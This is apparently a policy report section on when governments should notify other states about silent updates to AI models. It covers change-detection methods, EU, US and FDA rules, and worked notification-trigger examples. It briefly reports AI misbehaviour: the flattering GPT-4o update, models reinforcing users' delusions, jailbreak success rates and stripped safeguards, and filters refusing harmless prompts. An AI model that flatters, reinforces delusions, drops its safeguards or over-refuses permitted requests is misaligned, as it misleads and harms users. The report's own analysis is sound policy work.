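| Answered them when the prompt included a known trick for evading safeguards | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Answered opinion-survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Wrote code that ran without editing | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote working code, once researchers removed extra formatting | 52.0% | 70.0% |
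| Answered US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

GPT-3.5, by contrast, improved on prime numbers, from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 was getting worse, but Zou said that was very difficult to claim in general, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without the model losing capability. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in a first round of training that takes months, while later fine-tuning is cheap and frequent and affects which capabilities it displays. The code results support their argument. The June version's code had improved, but it failed an automatic test because the model put formatting marks around it.

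The results on prime numbers are less clear. The first version of the study used only primes, so a model could score perfectly by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 non-prime (composite) numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". They thought neither was doing the calculation. Chen and colleagues later added their own composites, and the March version still scored 84 percent. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues included easy ones such as even numbers. Apparently, the March version could identify many easy composites, and the June version no longer distinguished them from primes.

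The difference between behaviour and capability matters less to another state than it did in this debate. A model that starts answering dangerous questions helps an attacker whether it has learned something new or merely stopped refusing. Later training can also do more than Narayanan and Kapoor expected in 2023, as shown by Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was better than Kimi K3 at exploiting software flaws.

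### Detecting a change from outside

Newer methods can tell cheaply that a model has changed, but reveal little about how. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored models through APIs, the interfaces that let other software send requests to a model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Every hour the researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before. With *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* as the average log probabilities of token *i* in the two periods, and *n* as the number of tokens, they calculated:

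*S* = (1/*n*) × Σ |*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

The readings fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers flagged a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

Over more than four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes among 189 model services. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, so a company hosting a published model may still alter what its customers get. They found none among OpenAI's 19 services. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23 percent of the services they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter return the probabilities it needs.

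*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, which needs only the text of the answers. It uses inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two tokens. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break this tie, so an input that used to produce two different answers starts to produce only one. Three trials of one input are weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model that picks each token half the time will give the same one three times running in a quarter of cases (2 × ½ × ½ × ½). The study therefore combined up to five inputs per service and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. Over 23 days it found such shifts in 8 of 53 services. The hosting company Together AI had announced one of them in its public change log, where it said it was redirecting requests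 for one model to an entirely different one.

These methods are sensitive to the smallest alterations, but a foreign government would want to know whether a model had become more dangerous. That requires testing the behaviour of the version people use. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT in which a second AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the ordinary chat application. They also tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same API address, two months apart, and the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed.

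A model's reasoning can also hide a change in its behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its behaviour looked the same as a model trained only on correct advice until harmful examples made up 90 percent of the training set. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful examples grew. A developer that shortened a model's reasoning to save money could therefore expose a problem that an earlier update had caused. The experiment used small models and deliberately harmful training data, so it does not show how often this happens in commercial products.

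Developers can miss changes too. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) mention infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the faults affected 16 percent of requests to one model. Developers can give notice only of changes they know about, so a rule covering accidental changes would have to require notice once they are discovered.

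### Which silent updates matter to another state

Most silent updates affect product quality, such as how polite a chatbot is or how much formatting it adds to code, and foreign officials would have little use for notices about them. They would want to know if an update let a model carry out attacks that the baseline version could not, or if the developer removed a safeguard that the original notice had described.

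Suppose the United States had told other governments that filters screened hacking requests to Fable, and Anthropic relaxed the filters three months later. The weights would be the same, but the notice would be false, and network operators abroad might be relying on it. A rule could require the government that sent a notice to correct it before the developer weakens any safeguard named in it. Such a rule is easier to apply than a test of how much a model has improved, which the European Union addresses in its own rule on changed models.

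Developers would not need to give advance notice of stricter safeguards. The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026) collects users' complaints that Google tightened the filters in its Gemini app in August without saying so. If the complaints are right, the update annoyed customers without helping attackers. Developers also need to close newly discovered loopholes at once, which a 30-day wait would prevent.

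### Should reach alone make a change notifiable?

The case for counting users is that a small effect becomes large when enough people experience it. If the GPT-4o update had led one in 10,000 weekly users to act on a bad impulse, that would have been 50,000 people, many of them outside the United States. Reach also matters politically, because if a foreign chatbot suddenly began pushing one view of a country's domestic affairs to a large audience, that country's government might suspect an influence operation.

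An update usually changes a product's reach very little, so reach can't show whether the update is important. If governments had to notify other states of every change to a product with more than 100 million users, those states would receive many notices about tone and formatting. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in its first year, besides any smaller ones. The same rule would have missed a restricted release such as Claude Mythos Preview.

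The number of users would work better as a second condition. A rule could cover products above a certain number of users, but only when the developer weakens a safeguard or tells the model to favour a political position. Even this rule would not have given other states advance notice of Grok's change in May 2025, because xAI's management had not approved it. South African officials would have gained more from a contact in Washington they could ask whether the US government was involved. xAI published its explanation on 16 May, two days after the change, according to The Decoder (2025).

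## The European Union's rule on when a changed model counts as new, and other ways to define "major"

Developers update their chatbots too often for governments to report every change, so a notification rule that covers updates has to define which ones are major. Regulators in Europe and the United States have already had to decide when a changed model needs new paperwork. Some of their rules depend on how much computing power went into the change, while others leave most of the judgement to the developer.

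### Whose changes make a new model

The EU treats a developer's changes to its own model differently from changes made by anyone else. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities. Anything the developer, or a contractor working on its behalf, does to the model after that is part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after launch.

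The Commission chose a broad definition because developers compress models, merge their weights and use one model to train another, which makes it hard to tell whether the result is a new model. The definition suits a regulator that already has a file on the model, since the developer must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing risks throughout the model's life.

The EU definition would work much less well for notification between states. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so the two would apparently count as one model, even though the later version is much better at exploiting software flaws. A government that used this definition would send one notice for each pre-training run, however much the model changed afterwards.

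Later training can still require a developer to notify the Commission if it takes the model's total training compute past 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each update uses 5 percent of that amount. The developer must notify the Commission at the third update, which brings the total to just over 10²⁵ FLOP, and later updates would not cross the threshold again.

If a different company modifies the model, the Commission does consider the size of the change. That company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The law firm Orrick stresses in *EU Commission* (2025) that this threshold never applies to the original developer. The threshold is only indicative, and the guidelines do not bind companies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret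 the AI Act authoritatively.

The Commission used a fraction because training a large model takes more computing power than training a small one on the same data. One third is a high threshold. Someone modifying a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to use more than 10²⁶, which is California's threshold for an entire frontier model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that most fine-tuning falls below the one-third threshold. If the modifier of one of the most advanced models cannot find or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of 10²⁵, which in this example makes the threshold thirty times lower.

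The computing power used to change a model is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is, though. Users removed the safeguards from Amazon's Ergo in only a day, almost certainly with a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train it. Letting a model run code on outside computers may involve no additional training.

### Material changes under the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice covers changes of this kind. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code must explain in its Model Report why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. Examples include further training, access to more tools, and more inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer). New uses of the model, serious incidents and better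 testing methods can also require an update, so a developer may have to update the report even if the weights haven't changed.

If the developer makes a material change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It then has five business days to give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, so the office may receive it after the release. The developer can take up to 15 business days if it sends a shorter interim report without delay and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. A foreign government that relied on the AI Office for its information would hear even later.

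The developer judges whether a change is material, and it has a strong incentive to say no, because a material change requires a full risk assessment and the tests can take four weeks or more. The developer can reuse earlier results that are still valid, but a company that updates its product every week could hardly repeat the rest of the assessment each time.

Kwon and Casper describe a hypothetical company that assesses an internal system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but the company owes no update if it has classed each change as immaterial.

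The Code partly remedies this by also requiring developers to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed. A developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

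To use this last exemption, the developer compares the new model with the reference model on short tests of general and dangerous abilities. The new model must score no higher, apart from negligible differences or small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause serious harm, or know of any difference in behaviour or safeguards that would materially increase the danger. It must allow a wide enough margin for measurement error.

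A reference model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared. This limits gradual drift. Suppose Model B is slightly more capable than Model A and skipped part of the assessment because it resembled A. If the developer then builds Model C, which is slightly more capable than B, it apparently has to compare C with A. If it could compare C with B, small increases might add up without anyone assessing them. An international rule could likewise measure each change from the last notified version, the baseline, instead of from the most recent release.

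### "Substantially modified" in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) requires a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It does not define that phrase, but large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough. If one company chose a 10-point rise on a hacking test as its threshold and another chose a new pre-training run, an update that raised the score by 10 points without new pre-training would require a report only from the first.

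Published criteria still have some value. The law requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company can't legally ignore a criterion it has published. Foreign officials can also compare different companies' criteria and ask about a weak one. They may learn less about smaller frontier developers, which must publish transparency reports but not frameworks. A compliance guide from the legal publisher JD Supra, *California SB 53*, advises developers to define the phrase in their internal policies, which outsiders would not normally see.

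The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same wording. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law lets a new state office make rules, so New York might eventually define a substantial modification. California's Department of Technology must review several definitions in that state's law every year from 2027, but the required review does not cover this phrase.

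Developers seem comfortable with the phrase "substantially modified." Anthropic's own proposal for transparency rules would have companies update their system cards for substantially modified models. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was more specific. It defined a "post-training modification" to include giving a model new tools and removing its safeguards.

### Changes approved in advance

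The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI change a device without a new application if they follow a plan that the agency reviewed together with the device. In this "predetermined change control plan", the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI software in December 2024.

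For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it every three months on new scans. Under the plan, the maker would release a new version only if it found at least 92 percent of strokes in a fixed test and raised false alarms on no more than 8 percent of healthy patients. A version that passed could go straight to hospitals, but the maker would need a new application if it wanted the program to look for tumours too.

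A deployment notice could set out a range of expected changes in the same way. For example, the sender might write that the developer will retrain the model every week, that the model's score on an agreed hacking test will stay below 60 percent, and that filters will keep screening hacking requests. The sender would notify other governments of an update only if it went outside that range. Similarly, the Code of Practice already requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions under which their safety explanation would no longer hold. Governments could use some of those conditions as triggers for a notice.

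The comparison with the FDA is weak in two respects. First, the FDA can reject a plan that is too broad, but a state that receives a deployment notice has no veto. A sender could declare that the hacking score could fall anywhere between zero and 100 percent and never have to send another notice, so the agreement itself would have to limit how wide the range can be. Second, a stroke detector does one job, which its maker can test thoroughly, while the developer of a general-purpose model may not think of the ability that later causes trouble. OpenAI had no test for flattery before its GPT-4o update, so it could not have put a limit on flattery in a plan.

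### Half a year of small updates

Whether a changed model counts as new depends heavily on what the rule compares, as this invented example shows. Company X launches Model A, and the company's home government notifies other states. At launch, the model solves 45 percent of the tasks in an agreed hacking test. The company then releases an update every week for 26 weeks. Each update uses 5 percent of the original training compute and raises the score by 1.5 percentage points. By the end, the model solves 84 percent of the tasks. This is a fast rise, but Kimi's score on Moonshot's exploit test rose by more between July and October 2026.

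Suppose the agreement uses the EU's one-third threshold and applies it to the developer's own updates. If each update counts separately, none requires a notice, because 5 percent is far below 33.3 percent. If the updates count together, the total is 30 percent after six updates and 35 percent after the seventh, so a notice is due in week 7. If the count then restarts from zero, further notices are due in weeks 14 and 21.

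The same thing happens with a rule based on ability. Suppose a notice is due when the hacking score rises by at least 5 points. If each version is compared with the previous week's, the gain is never more than 1.5 points, so other governments receive no notice while the score nearly doubles. If each version is compared with the baseline, the gain is 4.5 points after three weeks and 6 after four, so the government sends a notice in week 4 and that week's version becomes the new baseline. This repeats every four weeks, giving six notices in 26 weeks.

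### Measurement error

These calculations assume that the company knows the exact score, but a test only estimates it. If a model gets about half of 500 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs, each on its own random set of 500 questions, has a standard error √2 times larger, or about 3.2 points. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the scores have to differ by about 6 points (1.96 × 3.2) before anyone can be confident that the model has changed.

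A 5-point threshold is therefore too small for such a test to detect reliably. Even if the model has not changed, about one comparison in 18 will show a rise of 5 points or more. A company that tested weekly for 26 weeks and compared each result with the same baseline run would have roughly a 40 percent chance of sending at least one needless notice. Missed rises are more common. If the true rise is 6 points, more than a third of comparisons will show a rise of less than 5.

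The company could use more questions, but it would need about 2,100 in each run to detect a difference of 3 points. Paired testing needs fewer questions. The company gives both versions the same questions, so neither gets an easier set, and looks only at those where the results differ.

Suppose both versions answer the same 500 questions. The new version gets 45 right that the old one got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old one got right. The net gain is 25 questions, or 5 points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of questions with different results, divided by the total number of questions. Here that is √65 / 500, or 1.6 points. A difference of just over 3 points is now enough, so the 5-point gain is clear. The comparison is more precise when the two versions are more similar, because fewer results differ.

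Even a paired test of this size could not reliably detect a weekly gain of 1.5 points. Comparing against the baseline version helps with this too, because the total gain grows each week while the measurement error stays about the same. The company would have to keep the baseline version able to run, and a trusted outsider should hold the questions so that they do not get into the training data. The company should also run each question several times, because a model may answer it differently each time.

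### Five triggers compared

The table applies five triggers to the same 26 weeks. It also assumes that Company X gives the model a new tool in week 10 and relaxes a filter in week 18.

| Trigger | Notices in 26 weeks | Cost | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version name | None to 26, depending on how the company names updates | Almost nothing | Keep the old name |
| One third of original compute, added up | 3 | Low, since developers track computing power | Improve the model without training it |
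| Rise of 5 points over the baseline version | 6 | High, because of repeated tests | Test the model with too little effort |
| New tool or weaker safeguard | 2 | Low | Describe tools and safeguards vaguely in the first notice |
| Fixed date every 13 weeks | 2 | Moderate and predictable | Release a large change just after reporting |

The version name is the weakest of these triggers, because the company chooses it for marketing reasons. A trigger based on computing power misses the new tool and the relaxed filter, while one based on tools and safeguards misses a 39-point rise in the hacking score. Reports on fixed dates cover every change the company is willing to list, but the information can be three months old.

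Officials would probably also stop reading notices carefully if they received too many. If six developers each updated four products weekly and every update required a notice, recipients would get 24 a week, or 624 in half a year, most of them about tone, speed or formatting. Fixed thresholds can also produce more notices over time as more models cross them. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned, in a statement published with the European Commission text, that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for about five to fifteen companies.

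### A combined rule

Drafters could use computing power to decide when a developer must test its model, and the results to decide when other governments hear about it. The Code of Practice does something similar within a company, since developers choose points, such as a certain amount of training or a new tool, at which they run quick tests. An international rule might have these parts:

- The developer runs a paired test whenever it has used another 10 percent of the original training compute, and before it adds a tool or weakens a safeguard described in the last notice.
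- The home government sends a notice if the score is at least 10 points above the baseline version, or if the developer is about to make such a change to tools or safeguards.
- Every six months, the government sends a short list of the other changes.
- Each notice sets a new baseline.

Company X would have to test every second week. In week 6 the model is 9 points above the baseline. In week 8 it is 12 points above, so the government sends a notice. It sends another for the new tool in week 10. By week 18 the score has risen another 12 points, and one notice can cover both the rise and the relaxed filter. In week 26 a third 12-point rise coincides with the six-monthly list. Other governments would receive four notices about 26 updates, but would have received more if the events had not coincided. With a threshold of 5 points, they would receive seven.

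Four notices for each of the 24 invented products would come to 96 in half a year, or about four a week, which a small office could read properly. Some notices would arrive late with testing every second week. The model had already gained 10.5 points in week 7, so customers had that version for a week before other governments heard about it. Weekly tests would remove this delay but double the cost of testing.

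The combined rule would have required a notice for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which gained almost 48 points over K3, but not for the GPT-4o update, because excessive flattery would not have raised a hacking score. The rule could also miss a more serious change, such as a gradual improvement in a model's ability to manipulate people, if the agreement included no test for it. The six-monthly list might then include the updates but not their effect.

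A model that already solves 93 percent of the test's tasks cannot gain another 10 points, so governments would have to agree on harder tasks before the best models reached that score. They would also have to set how many attempts and how much computing power the model gets, or a developer could keep the score down by giving it too little of either.

Developers would probably ask for an exemption for urgent updates, although updates that tighten safeguards would not require notice anyway. A broad exemption would be risky because a government could use it to avoid giving notice, as Russia appears to have done with the exemption for snap exercises. If a developer urgently had to relax a filter that was blocking hospital staff, for example, its government could send the notice the same day.
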